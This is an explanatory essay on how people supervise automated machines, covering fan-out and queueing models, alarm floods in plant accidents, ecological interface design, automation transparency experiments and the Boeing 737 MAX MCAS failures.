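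Autonomy can still help by choosing which pictures to send. *Enabling human-robot cooperation in scientific exploration of bandwidth-limited environments* (Jamieson, 2020) presents a method by which an exploring robot learns during a mission what scientists find interesting. The robot sends them selected images and uses their judgements to decide where to go next. Combined with another of the thesis's methods, this let a robot collect up to 230% more scientifically relevant observations than one following a fixed back-and-forth path. The robot still uses the link, but each image it sends can improve many later decisions. As with the school bus, the risk is that people can judge only the images the robot selects.

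Emergencies also require more than a short answer, because the remote assistant has to understand a scene that no prepared question covers. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, for example, a remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB.

Such needs may also arise in many vehicles at once. According to Engadget, a power cut in December 2025 put out San Francisco's traffic lights and left several Waymo cars stuck in the road. An event like this can put a whole fleet in the same unfamiliar situation within the same few minutes, and may also disable mobile phone masts. The network and the staff then have to cope with the peak demand for data and human attention, so a low average is little help.

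## How many machines one person can watch

A person can usually supervise far more machines by answering their requests than by watching them constantly. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) treats attention as a single channel that handles one source of information at a time, which limits how many machines a person can watch. While a supervisor looks at one display, uncertainty about the others grows because their readings change and the supervisor forgets them.

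How soon the supervisor must look again depends on how fast a reading can change. Shannon had shown that 2W samples per second are enough to reconstruct a signal whose fastest component is W hertz. If each look lasts d seconds, the display takes up a share 2Wd of the supervisor's time, and the shares cannot add up to more than the whole:

Σ 2Wᵢdᵢ ≤ 1

To follow a signal of 0.05 hertz, the supervisor has to look at its display once every ten seconds. If each look lasts half a second, the display takes up 5% of the supervisor's time, so one person can watch 20 such displays.

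The length of a look depends on how precisely the supervisor has to read the display. Senders and colleagues started from the Hick-Hyman law and proposed

d = K log₂(A/E) + C

where A is the typical size of the signal's swings, E is the error the task allows, K is the time per bit and C is a fixed time for moving the eyes. Halving the permitted error adds one bit. At 0.2 seconds per bit, a half-second look becomes 0.7 seconds, and the limit drops from 20 displays to 14. Senders and colleagues suggested that designers use this sum before adding an instrument to a panel, to check that the operator has time for it.

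### Watching dials in the laboratory

Senders first tested the theory on five undergraduates, who watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. The pointers' bandwidths (W) ranged from 0.08 to 0.64 hertz. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) reports that the students looked at each dial about 0.05 + 2.44W times a second, slightly more often than the theory requires.

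With six dials, five high school students, each with at least ten hours of training, looked at each dial about 0.18 + 0.61W times a second, where W is the dial's bandwidth in hertz. The bandwidths added up to 1.2 hertz, as they had with four dials, so the theoretical rate was 2.4 looks a second in both experiments. By the fitted lines, the undergraduates with four dials made about 3.1 looks a second and the high school students made 1.8. The high school students looked at the fastest dial half as often as the theory requires and at the slowest dial more than three times as often. Senders thought the students kept forgetting what the slow dials had shown.

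Another possible explanation is that people read a pointer's speed as well as its position. In theory this halves the number of looks they need, which would raise the limit in the earlier example from 20 displays to 40. But it doesn't explain why people behaved so differently with four dials and with six.

Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 university students and a modern eye tracker. The students' looks followed almost the same line as in Senders's experiment, even though they had practised for only 20 seconds. The eye tracker also showed how the pointers were moving when people looked at them, which Senders's film camera could not. People were two to three times as likely to look at a pointer close to its limit as at one 45 degrees away. They also tended to look at fast pointers, whether these were approaching the limit or moving away from it. A later replication,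 *Expectancy or Salience?* (2023), also concluded that both a dial's bandwidth and its visual prominence guide attention.

The students in the 2018 experiment responded within half a second to only about half of the crossings. On the slowest dial they caught 31%, although they looked at it much more often than the theory requires. The task was unusually demanding, with about one crossing a second. Most supervisors instead face long periods in which nothing happens. Senders and colleagues warned that their theory was meant for people working at full load.

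### Looking again sooner when trouble is near

People who look more often at a pointer near its limit are behaving sensibly. Most supervisors don't need to know every reading, only whether one is about to go out of bounds. For this case, Elkind worked out how long a supervisor can safely look away. Suppose a signal varies around zero with standard deviation σ, its present reading is Y and its limit is L. The next look is due when

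ρY + nσ√(1 − ρ²) = L

Here ρ is the correlation between the current reading and the one at the next look. It starts at 1 and falls as time passes. The first term is the best prediction of the new reading, and the second is a safety margin that widens as the prediction gets less certain. With n = 2, the supervisor accepts about a 2% chance that the signal will be over the limit at the next look.

If a signal's limit is 1.8 standard deviations from its average and its correlation fades with a time constant of ten seconds, a supervisor can look away for 8.3 seconds when the reading is at its average, but for only 1.2 seconds when it is one standard deviation closer to the limit. If each look takes half a second, one person could watch 16 such signals while all of them are at their averages, but only two when all of them are one standard deviation closer to their limits. A supervisor who copes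 easily on a quiet day may be unable to keep up when several machines get into difficulty together.

### Fan-out

Machines that can look after themselves for a while don't need looks every few seconds. Robotics researchers describe them with two averages, which Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, define. *Neglect time* is how long a machine keeps performing acceptably without attention. *Interaction time* is how long an operator must then spend on it to restore or maintain its performance. Fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise without their performance dropping, follows from the two:

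fan-out = T/I + 1

where T is the neglect time and I the interaction time. If a robot runs for ten minutes by itself and then needs 30 seconds of help, the operator can help 20 other robots during those ten minutes, so the fan-out is 21.

This assumes that the operator always turns to the right robot at the right moment and understands its situation at once. Cummings and co-authors therefore proposed including the time a machine waits for attention in the interaction time. With a 30-second wait per request, the fan-out falls to 600/(30 + 30) + 1 = 11.

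The correction is exact if the operator spends those 30 seconds working out which robot needs help and what has happened to it. It isn't exact when a robot waits in a queue, because the operator is using that time to help another robot. In that case the formula acts as a penalty for leaving machines idle, and a company that doesn't mind idle robots could assign more than 11 to each operator.

### Requests that arrive together

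Fan-out is calculated from averages, so it doesn't account for requests for help that bunch together. A fan-out of 21 is achievable only if each robot needs help just as the operator finishes with the one before. In practice, two robots may need help at once and then none for several minutes, and the operator can't save that idle time for later.

Senders and colleagues saw that queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, could handle this problem. The displays or machines are the customers, and the supervisor is the only server. In a simple version, neglect and interaction times vary randomly around their averages, following what statisticians call an exponential distribution. The probability that none of N machines needs the operator is then

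P₀ = 1 / Σ [N!/(N − n)!] (I/T)ⁿ

with n running from 0 to N, and the average wait is

N × I/(1 − P₀) − T − I

For the robots in the example, this gives the following results.

| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait | Wait for the last robot if all ask at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 7 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 11 | 51% | 23 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 16 | 71% | 48 seconds | 7.5 minutes |
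| 21 | 87% | 95 seconds | 10 minutes |

The average wait reaches 30 seconds at about 13 robots, fairly close to the 11 that the corrected fan-out formula gives. An operator with 11 robots is idle about half the time. This spare time keeps the waits short, though it may look like waste to a manager.

Sharing the work also shortens waits. When two operators each look after 11 robots, a robot that needs help waits 23 seconds on average. If the operators share all 22 robots, the average wait falls to about 9 seconds, because neither operator sits idle while a robot waits for the other. This gives robotaxi companies a good reason to pool their assistants.

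The last column of the table shows a different kind of bunching. The formula assumes that requests are independent, but they aren't in an event like the San Francisco power cut. Pooling then helps much less, because everyone in the pool is busy at once.

When a queue forms, the order in which the operator handles it also matters. Eisma and colleagues describe a 1966 model by Carbonell, in which looking at one instrument delays checking the others and raises the risk that one of them will cross its limit unseen. The best choice is the instrument with the highest risk, calculated from the probability of a crossing and the harm it would cause. People who run many software agents face the same problem, so Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, treats their oversight as a problem of allocating attention.

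Some requests also lead to others. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulated defence of an oil platform in which one operator directs aircraft, surface vessels and underwater vehicles. To deal with an unknown contact, the operator sends a surface vessel to it, identifies it from a picture when the vessel arrives and, if it is an enemy, assigns an underwater vehicle and then orders the attack. An enemy contact therefore joins the operator's queue four times. The model is a network of queues served by people, software agents and vehicles, so a delay at any of them holds up the later steps.

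### A search with two to eight vehicles

Crandall and colleagues tested how performance changes with the number of machines. Sixty-four people had eight minutes to direct simulated vehicles that collected objects from a building before it blew up. Each participant did this with two, four, six and eight vehicles. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a city on a map of the United States, a stand-in for interpreting a camera image. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of vehicles still inside at the end.

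Participants collected more objects with four vehicles than with two, and more again with six. They also lost more vehicles as the teams grew. Neither count changed significantly between six and eight vehicles. The shared deadline may have contributed to the losses, since every vehicle had to get out at about the same time.

These results make it hard to give fan-out as a single number. With six vehicles, people got more done than with four but also lost more vehicles. Six is the better choice if a vehicle is worth no more than an object, as the scoring assumed, but it could be a bad one if the vehicles carry passengers.

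Some participants had help from one or both of two programs. The first suggested two possible cities and was right about 70% to 75% of the time. The second let idle vehicles choose their own destinations unless the operator objected within 15 seconds. Participants with both programs collected significantly more objects than those with neither, but either program alone had no statistically clear effect. Neither program significantly reduced the number of vehicles lost. The software may have saved the operators work without helping them notice which vehicle was about to run out of time.

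Crandall and colleagues also built a queue-like simulation from the records of participants who had no software help. It predicted fairly well how many objects the participants with software help would collect, but those with two self-directing vehicles lost more vehicles than it predicted. The researchers suggest, without evidence for or against it, that these people trusted the automation too much. A model based only on how long people take cannot account for too much trust.

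### A hundred vehicles under one commander

One commander directed more than 100 vehicles, rather than six or eight, in the final field exercise of OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied the people who commanded OFFSET's swarms of ground and air vehicles at US Army urban training sites.

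In engineers.scot's *Swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (2024), Adams explains that the commander selected a "play" and could make minor adjustments to it, like a quarterback in American football. The commander didn't handle the vehicles one by one. Choosing one of 32 plays, for example, takes five bits, whether the play moves ten vehicles or a hundred. If each play directs a group of 20 vehicles, a commander with 100 vehicles has only five groups to track. The swarm result doesn't contradict the fan-out formula, which applies only when an operator attends to machines individually.

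The researchers asked commanders about their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes, and also took physiological measurements in the final exercise. IEEE Spectrum reports that commanders were overloaded only 3% of the time in one especially difficult, several-day exercise. Adams says in Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that the commanders still completed their missions.

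Three per cent of a three-hour mission is only about five minutes, but overload is most likely when a lot is happening, which is also when a mistake can do the most damage. Workload also measures strain, not what the commander noticed. A commander who had lost track of half the swarm might feel less busy. To judge supervision, one would also need to know how many vehicles failed or went astray, and how long the commander took to find out.

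The ratio of one person to 100 vehicles also leaves out other people's work. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how one OFFSET team divided the human work into five roles. The swarm commander set objectives and planned the mission but did not command the vehicles directly. A swarm operator turned the plan into tactics, a health engineer looked after the state of the swarm, and a field operations officer and support staff did the rest. A business that budgeted for one employee per 100 machines based on these trials would probably need more staff than it planned for.

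### Delivery robots in Seoul

Businesses have a strong reason to seek such ratios. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams gives delivery drones as an example of machines that companies will want to deploy in large numbers under one person. Companies that use delivery robots on pavements are already moving towards such ratios.

Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean food delivery service Baemin, started delivering groceries by robot in the Gangnam district of Seoul in February 2025. The Korea Times' *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (2026) gives the company's figures after almost two years. The fleet has grown from four robots to more than 20, and remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their original level. One operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from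 two or three.

Part of the increase comes from better robots. If they need help an eighth as often and each intervention takes as long as before, the fan-out formula predicts a rise from two or three robots per operator to between 9 and 17. The company also changed what operators do. According to Segye Ilbo's *배민 배달로봇 ‘딜리’ 상용화 2년…99.2% 스스로 달린다*, an operator originally had to watch two or three robots continuously, but the system now alerts operators only to situations that need remote action. Watching time therefore no longer limits how many robots an operator can handle, but the operator depends on the system to recognise when a robot is in trouble.

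The 99.2% in the headline is a share of distance, not of journeys. On a two-kilometre trip, 0.8% of the distance is 16 metres, so every delivery could involve a person and the robots would still reach 99.2%. Distance also leaves out time spent standing still, so a robot that waits five minutes at a kerb for an operator adds nothing to the kilometres driven with human help.

The robots drive about 7,000 kilometres a month by themselves, which leaves roughly 56 kilometres with human help. At an assumed walking pace of 5 kilometres an hour, that is about 11 hours of remote driving, spread over about 420 hours of service. One operator could easily manage this if the requests were evenly spaced and the robots kept moving while they received help. The company's figures don't include how long robots wait or how often several need help at once, so they can't show whether one person is enough on a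 busy evening. However, delays matter less for these robots than for almost any other machine, because they are slow and can stop safely on a pavement.

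## How displays shape what a supervisor notices

A supervisor with time to look at every machine can still miss a problem if the display leaves it out or shows it in a form that takes too long to interpret. Adding more data may not help, since the supervisor can overlook a crucial reading on a crowded screen.

### Three levels of situation awareness

The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels. For someone who oversees 20 delivery robots, they might look like this:

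- *Perception*: the operator sees that one robot has stopped.
- *Comprehension*: the operator realises that it is stuck at a kerb and not waiting for a pedestrian.
- *Projection*: the operator expects it to block the pavement when another robot arrives in two minutes.

A display can support one level but not the others. A map with 20 dots shows where the robots are, but the operator still has to work out which of the stationary robots are in trouble.

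To measure situation awareness, Endsley developed a technique in which researchers stop a simulation at random moments, blank the screens and ask the operator questions, such as which robots are standing still, why, and which will need help within a minute. They then compare the answers with the simulator's records. This measures what operators know rather than what they think they know, but it depends on memory, so an operator who has forgotten a reading but knows where to find it gets no credit. Some researchers therefore leave the screens on, ask the questions while the operator works, and time the answers. Self-rating questionnaires are easier to use but less trustworthy, since someone who has missed an event doesn't know to give a lower rating.

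### The ironies of automation

Automation can weaken situation awareness by taking away the work that maintains it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper on industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider people slow and unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they could not automate, many of which are rare and difficult. The operator also has to watch for failures of the automation, although people are poor at watching for rare events.

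Operators who only watch an automated process also forget how it responds to manual control, and then have to take over when something has gone wrong and control is hardest. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which need manual intervention least often, may require the most spending on operator training. A recent example is Waymo's tool for moving stopped cars, which its staff had used only in training as of February 2026.

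The delivery robots in Seoul are a partial exception. Each robot needs help less often than it once did, but the number of robots per operator has grown in about the same proportion. If each robot makes as many deliveries as before, an operator still handles roughly the same number of interventions. In a plant with one operator and one process, the operator intervenes less often as the process needs less help. But the robots presumably handle more of the easy cases themselves now, so the cases left to the operator are probably harder, and the operator has not watched them develop.

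### One light and a hundred alarms

During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened to let off pressure, as it should, but then failed to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

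The light showed only the command sent to the valve, so it gave the operators no information about the valve beyond what the command already implied. They needed a reading from the valve itself. A sensor there could have driven the same light with the same single bit, and the operators would probably have found the leak much sooner.

Their mistaken belief about the valve also affected how they interpreted other readings. An emergency system had automatically started pumping in water, but the operators went by the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling circuit, and worried that the plant was filling up. They cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. In Endsley's terms, they perceived the level but did not comprehend what it meant. The commission found that if they had left the flow alone, the core would have escaped damage despite the stuck valve.

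More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments went off scale. The printer that listed the alarms was too slow to keep up and ran more than an hour behind events. Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant, had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it.

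Most of these alarms probably contained little information. If one fault always sets off the same sequence of 100 alarms, an operator who knows the sequence learns nothing from the last 99, though one who doesn't know it still has to explain them all.

The President's Commission blamed the Three Mile Island accident on poor training and procedures as well as the control room, and found that the reactor's manufacturer and the regulator had disregarded earlier warnings. In 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, and the operators there had also interfered with the emergency water supply. That reactor was running at only 9% power, and a backup valve was shut after about 20 minutes, so the incident had no serious consequences. The commission thought the Three Mile Island control room might be adequate for normal operation, which suggests how a poor display can go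 uncorrected for years.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

In July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guidance page from Britain's workplace safety regulator, notes that staff had faced a barrage of alarms for the five hours before the explosion. In the last 11 minutes, two operators received 275 alarms, according to HSE's investigation report. One valve was shut while the control system showed it as open (the reverse of the fault at Three Mile Island), so liquid built up in a vessel that could not drain.

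The summary of HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* criticises the displays because the graphics gave no overview of the process and the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. Other causes included poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and the staff's attempt to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

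An alarm rate of 275 in 11 minutes averages one every 2.4 seconds. At an ordinary reading speed of about 20 characters a second, a 40-character message takes two seconds to read. One person could just about have read every alarm as it appeared, but would have had almost no time to think about any of them.

Alarm guidance bases its limits on how long operators take to respond. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), which draws on the main standards, assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, take action and see the process recover. Its target for steady operation is about one alarm per ten minutes for each operator's console, or 144 a day. During an upset, the target is no more than ten in any ten minutes. Anything above that is an *alarm flood*, which ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. A plant should spend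 less than 1% of its time in alarm flood, which allows more than three and a half days a year.

| Case | Alarms | Alarms per ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Target for steady operation | 144 a day | 1 |
| Target for the worst ten minutes | 10 | 10 |
| Three Mile Island | More than 100 in the first few minutes | More than 100 |
| One shift at an Esso site | 8,500 in 12 hours | 118 |
| Milford Haven | 275 in 11 minutes | 250, or 125 per operator |

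Operators at Esso were expected to handle 300 or 400 alarms even on an ordinary day, more than twice the target, according to an account quoted in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*.

Even ten alarms in ten minutes would create 100 minutes of work if each took ten minutes to deal with properly. Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, cautions that operators can keep up this rate only briefly, and only if the alarms are simple. The targets are still in use. The international standard, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), made only minor technical changes to the 2014 edition, and the best-known industry guide, by the engineering users' association EEMUA (2024), is now in its fourth edition.

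Software has contributed to the problem by making alarms easy to add. On an old control panel, each alarm needed its own light and wiring, so engineers had to ration them. In a modern control system, they can add one by typing in a limit. HSE's remedy is to require a defined response for every alarm. The IChemE guidance also recommends giving only about 5% of alarms the highest priority and dealing first with the few "bad actors" that go off repeatedly for no good reason. Removing an alarm can hide a real fault, but so can keeping it if operators have learned to ignore it. People who approve a software agent's requests all day also face this problem.

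### Drawing the laws that a plant obeys

An alarm covers a condition that engineers foresaw, and usually depends on a single reading. After Milford Haven, HSE's investigators recommended that displays also summarise how much material enters and leaves a process. *Ecological interface design*, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen had proposed a few years earlier, builds a whole display on this idea. Designers list the plant's goals, the physical laws that govern them, the functions that serve them, and the components that carry out those functions, including their locations. They then draw these relationships so that an operator can see when one no longer holds, whatever the cause. This means the designers don't have to foresee every fault.

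Vicente and colleagues tested the method on DURESS, a simulated plant with two tanks of water. The operator sets pumps, valves and heaters so that each tank delivers water at a required rate and temperature. A conventional display shows the components, their settings and the targets. The ecological display adds the flows of water and heat. By conservation of mass, the volume of water in each tank must obey

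rate of change of volume = inflow − outflow

The display draws the inflow as a horizontal bar at the top of the tank and the outflow as a bar at the bottom, with a line joining their ends. When the flows are equal, the line is vertical and the level should stay the same. When the inflow is greater, the line leans one way and the level should rise, faster the more the line leans. A similar drawing shows the balance of heat. Another line connects the two drawings, because the water's temperature depends on the heat in the tank divided by the volume of water.

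Suppose the display shows 8 litres per second flowing in and 8 flowing out, but the level shows the tank losing 2 litres per second. The line is vertical, so the operator can see at once that the level should not be moving. Either the tank is leaking or a meter is wrong. On a display without the flows, the operator would see only a falling level, which could have several harmless causes.

In the longest DURESS experiment, Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1996) had six people run the plant for about an hour every weekday for six months, three with each display. The two groups took about the same time on average to complete routine tasks, but people with the conventional display occasionally took more than twice their usual time, even after months of practice. The group with the ecological display also diagnosed faults more accurately and recovered from them faster.

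Each group had only three people, and individuals differed a lot. The ecological display also contained readings that the conventional one lacked, so this comparison cannot show how much of the benefit came from the drawing and how much from the extra data. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, report benefits in many other laboratory studies. They also note that more than fifteen years after the method was introduced, the nuclear industry had not widely adopted it, partly because researchers had done few realistic tests.

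The method depends on accurate sensors. A drawing based on the command sent to a valve, instead of the valve's actual position, would have repeated the error at Three Mile Island. The method also works best where exact laws apply, such as the conservation laws that govern water and heat. No comparable equation shows whether a delivery robot has chosen a sensible route.

### Showing a machine's reasons

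Designers can display the reasoning behind a machine's decisions, which researchers call *automation transparency*. A widely used model of transparency, similar to Endsley's three levels, covers the machine's goals, the reasons for its advice and the outcome it predicts. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, in which transparency greatly improved accuracy, moderately improved speed and increased situation awareness. Transparency also made people depend more on the automation, which helps only when the automation is right.

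An experiment with uncrewed vehicles shows how these effects combine. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two vehicles for each of 200 missions. A program recommended one and was right 75% of the time. With low transparency, the students saw how much weight the program gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. With high transparency, they also saw which vehicle the program rated better on each factor, and how it had calculated the scores from conditions such as rain. A careful student could catch a mistake by comparing these calculations with the map.

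About half the students received no information on how confident the program was. Their results were as follows.

| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Overall accuracy, calculated from the first two rows, rose from about 82% to just over 86%. When the same students practiced without advice, they had chosen correctly 84% of the time and taken 14 seconds. Advice with little explanation saved time but did not improve their choices, while fuller explanations slightly improved both speed and accuracy.

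But a supervisor matters most when the program is wrong. Of every 25 wrong recommendations, the students accepted about seven with either display. Signal detection theory helps explain why the fuller display made so little difference here. It separates people's ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice (d′) from their readiness to agree (c):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of correct advice that people accept, F is the share of wrong advice that they accept, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A lower c means that people agree more readily. Calculated from the averages in the table, d′ rises from about 1.6 to 2.0 with the fuller display, so the students told correct and wrong advice apart better. But c falls from −0.23 to −0.36, which means they also agreed more readily, and as a result they accepted wrong advice only slightly less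 often.

If the students' tendency to agree with the advice (c) had stayed the same, they would have rejected about 77% of the wrong advice instead of 73%. Agreeing more often was still a sensible way to score well on this task, because most of the advice was correct and their overall accuracy would otherwise have been slightly lower.

Later results were less favourable. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two more experiments on a similar task, with a program that was right 80% of the time. High transparency did not significantly improve accuracy in either, though it made decisions faster in the second. When the researchers pooled six of their group's experiments, transparency improved accuracy, speed, workload and trust on average, but people still rejected no more of the wrong advice and were more inclined to agree with the program. Since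 all six experiments used much the same task, the pooled result may not apply to other kinds of work.

The 2025 experiments also tested whether people make better use of explanations when they ask for them. Participants could choose the fuller display for each mission. They did so 41% of the time, and more often when a mission seemed difficult. They did not choose it more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus, and having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate.

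In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues separated the extra information from the recommendation. They expected the information to help most when people had no recommendation. Participants did seem to examine it more closely then, but it improved their decisions only when it came with a recommendation.

Transparency may also help less when a machine carries out whole procedures. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that transparency helped with automation that controls individual components, but a third experiment, on automation that took over the steps of a procedure, did not replicate the benefits. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, point out that plant owners and regulators also have to trace what the automation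 did after a failure. A complete record helps them do this more than a clear display does.

### Showing how sure a machine is

In the 2024 experiment, the other half of the students saw each recommendation labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", which they had learned meant a 90% or a 60% chance of being right. With "highly confident" advice, they accepted more of the correct recommendations (91%, against 87% with "somewhat confident") but rejected fewer of the wrong ones (64%, against 74%). Overall, Tatasciore and colleagues found that students with the label did no better than students without it.

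The label contained very little information. When a program is right 75% of the time, the uncertainty about any one recommendation is 0.81 bits. A 60% chance of being right leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty and a 90% chance leaves 0.47. Each label appeared on half of the missions, so the average uncertainty after seeing one was

½ × 0.97 + ½ × 0.47 = 0.72 bits

The label therefore supplied about 0.09 bits. Even "somewhat confident" advice was more likely to be right than wrong, so a student who could not check it should have accepted it.

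An earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore and colleagues discuss, had a better result. Pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft were less likely to follow bad advice when they could see the system's current confidence. Low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so the pilots could do better just by rejecting it. Some rejected it every time, including when it was right. The difference between the two studies suggests that a confidence display helps most when low confidence is a good reason to reject the advice.

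### Explanations from AI models

Experiments have found similar problems with explanations of AI advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered on their own, then again after seeing an AI's prediction, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after they saw the explanation, but their final accuracy was 48.8%, no better than with the prediction alone.

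*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how often people followed correct advice from an AI or overrode wrong advice. The rate was 61.8% when they saw only the AI's overall advice, and 66.9% when they also saw an explanation and separate advice for each type of data. The rate rose because people followed the AI more often, and they got no better at spotting its errors. The AI was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by always following it.

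In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations had no measurable effect on people's confidence in their decisions, which averaged 5.7 to 5.8 out of 7 whether they saw one of two kinds of explanation or none. Confidence was hardly lower when the AI's advice was wrong, at 5.6 to 5.8.

In a question-answering experiment, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that people appropriately switched their answers 12% more often when the AI's explanation referred to specific evidence in the question. The AI's stated confidence had little influence on switching. A likely reason is that people can check evidence for themselves, but not a confidence figure. When the Waymo assistant in Austin had to judge whether a school bus had active signals, a question that pointed to the stop arms in the picture might have helped more than a confidence percentage.

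Designers can also make people do some of the checking. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to engage with an explanation before deciding. A stricter approach would have supervisors record their own answer before seeing the machine's. The drawback is that people who start out confident are harder to persuade. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each additional point of initial confidence lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting AI recommendation by about 42%. Confident supervisors are therefore less likely to follow bad advice when they are right, but also less likely to accept a correction when they are wrong.

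## When old interfaces are used to watch new machines

A display that served its operators well for years can become inadequate when engineers change the machine behind it. The machine gains new software and takes over more of the work, while its supervisors keep the same screens, the same switches and often much the same training. The interface can then fail in three ways:

- *Missing indication*: the interface has no place to show something the new machine does, or a fault it can now have.
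- *Late or unclear indication*: the information arrives, but too late or in a form that doesn't lead the supervisor to the right conclusion in time.
- *Missing control*: the supervisor knows what ought to happen, but no switch or command expresses it.

Each failure needs a different remedy. An extra reading can fix a missing indication, but it may make a confusing screen worse, and it doesn't help a supervisor who has no suitable switch. Accidents also have causes outside the interface, such as faulty software, poor training or bad management. To separate these from interface failures, one can ask whether the same crew, with the same training and software, would probably have avoided the accident with a better interface.

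### New software in the 737 cockpit

The Boeing 737 MAX is the latest version of an airliner that first flew in the 1960s. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing countered this with new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how the original version of MCAS worked. If a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor measured too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer's movement with the trim switches on the control wheel. If the sensor's reading was still too high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

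A fault in either of the aircraft's two angle sensors could trigger MCAS. On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the difference was 59 degrees. Both aircraft crashed soon after take-off, and 346 people died.

The false readings also set off several other warnings. Boeing had tested how pilots respond to an unexpected stabilizer movement, but it moved the stabilizer directly, without simulating a sensor fault that might cause it to move. Its test pilots therefore faced a much simpler situation.

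| What the pilots could notice | Boeing's simulator tests | Both accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of the stabilizer moving, such as heavier controls | Yes | Yes |
| Control column shaking to warn of a stall | No | Yes |
| Alert that the airspeed readings disagreed | No | Yes |
| Alert that the altitude readings disagreed | No | Yes |

All of the warnings came from one fault, so, as in an alarm flood, the pilots could learn little about the cause from how many there were. Most of the warnings drew attention to speed and altitude rather than to the stabilizer.

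Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer and follow a memorised procedure. But MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts. The Lion Air crew faced more than 20 bursts in six minutes and countered all but the last few with their trim switches. Each correction worked for a few seconds, which may have made the fault look less like a runaway.

The cockpit also had no indication that MCAS was acting, and Lion Air's pilots had no working alert for a disagreement between the angle sensors. Boeing had intended every MAX to have that alert, but a software error restricted it to aircraft with an optional gauge. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

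It is unclear whether a sensor alert would have saved the Lion Air aircraft. On its previous flight, a different crew faced the same fault without the alert and landed safely. The captain cut power to the stabilizer's motor, restored it, saw the problem return and cut the power again. This test gave the crew the information that the display lacked. But after landing, the captain could report only the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light for control pressure, and the next crew took off with the same fault. An alert that identified the sensor might therefore have helped the mechanics more than the pilots.

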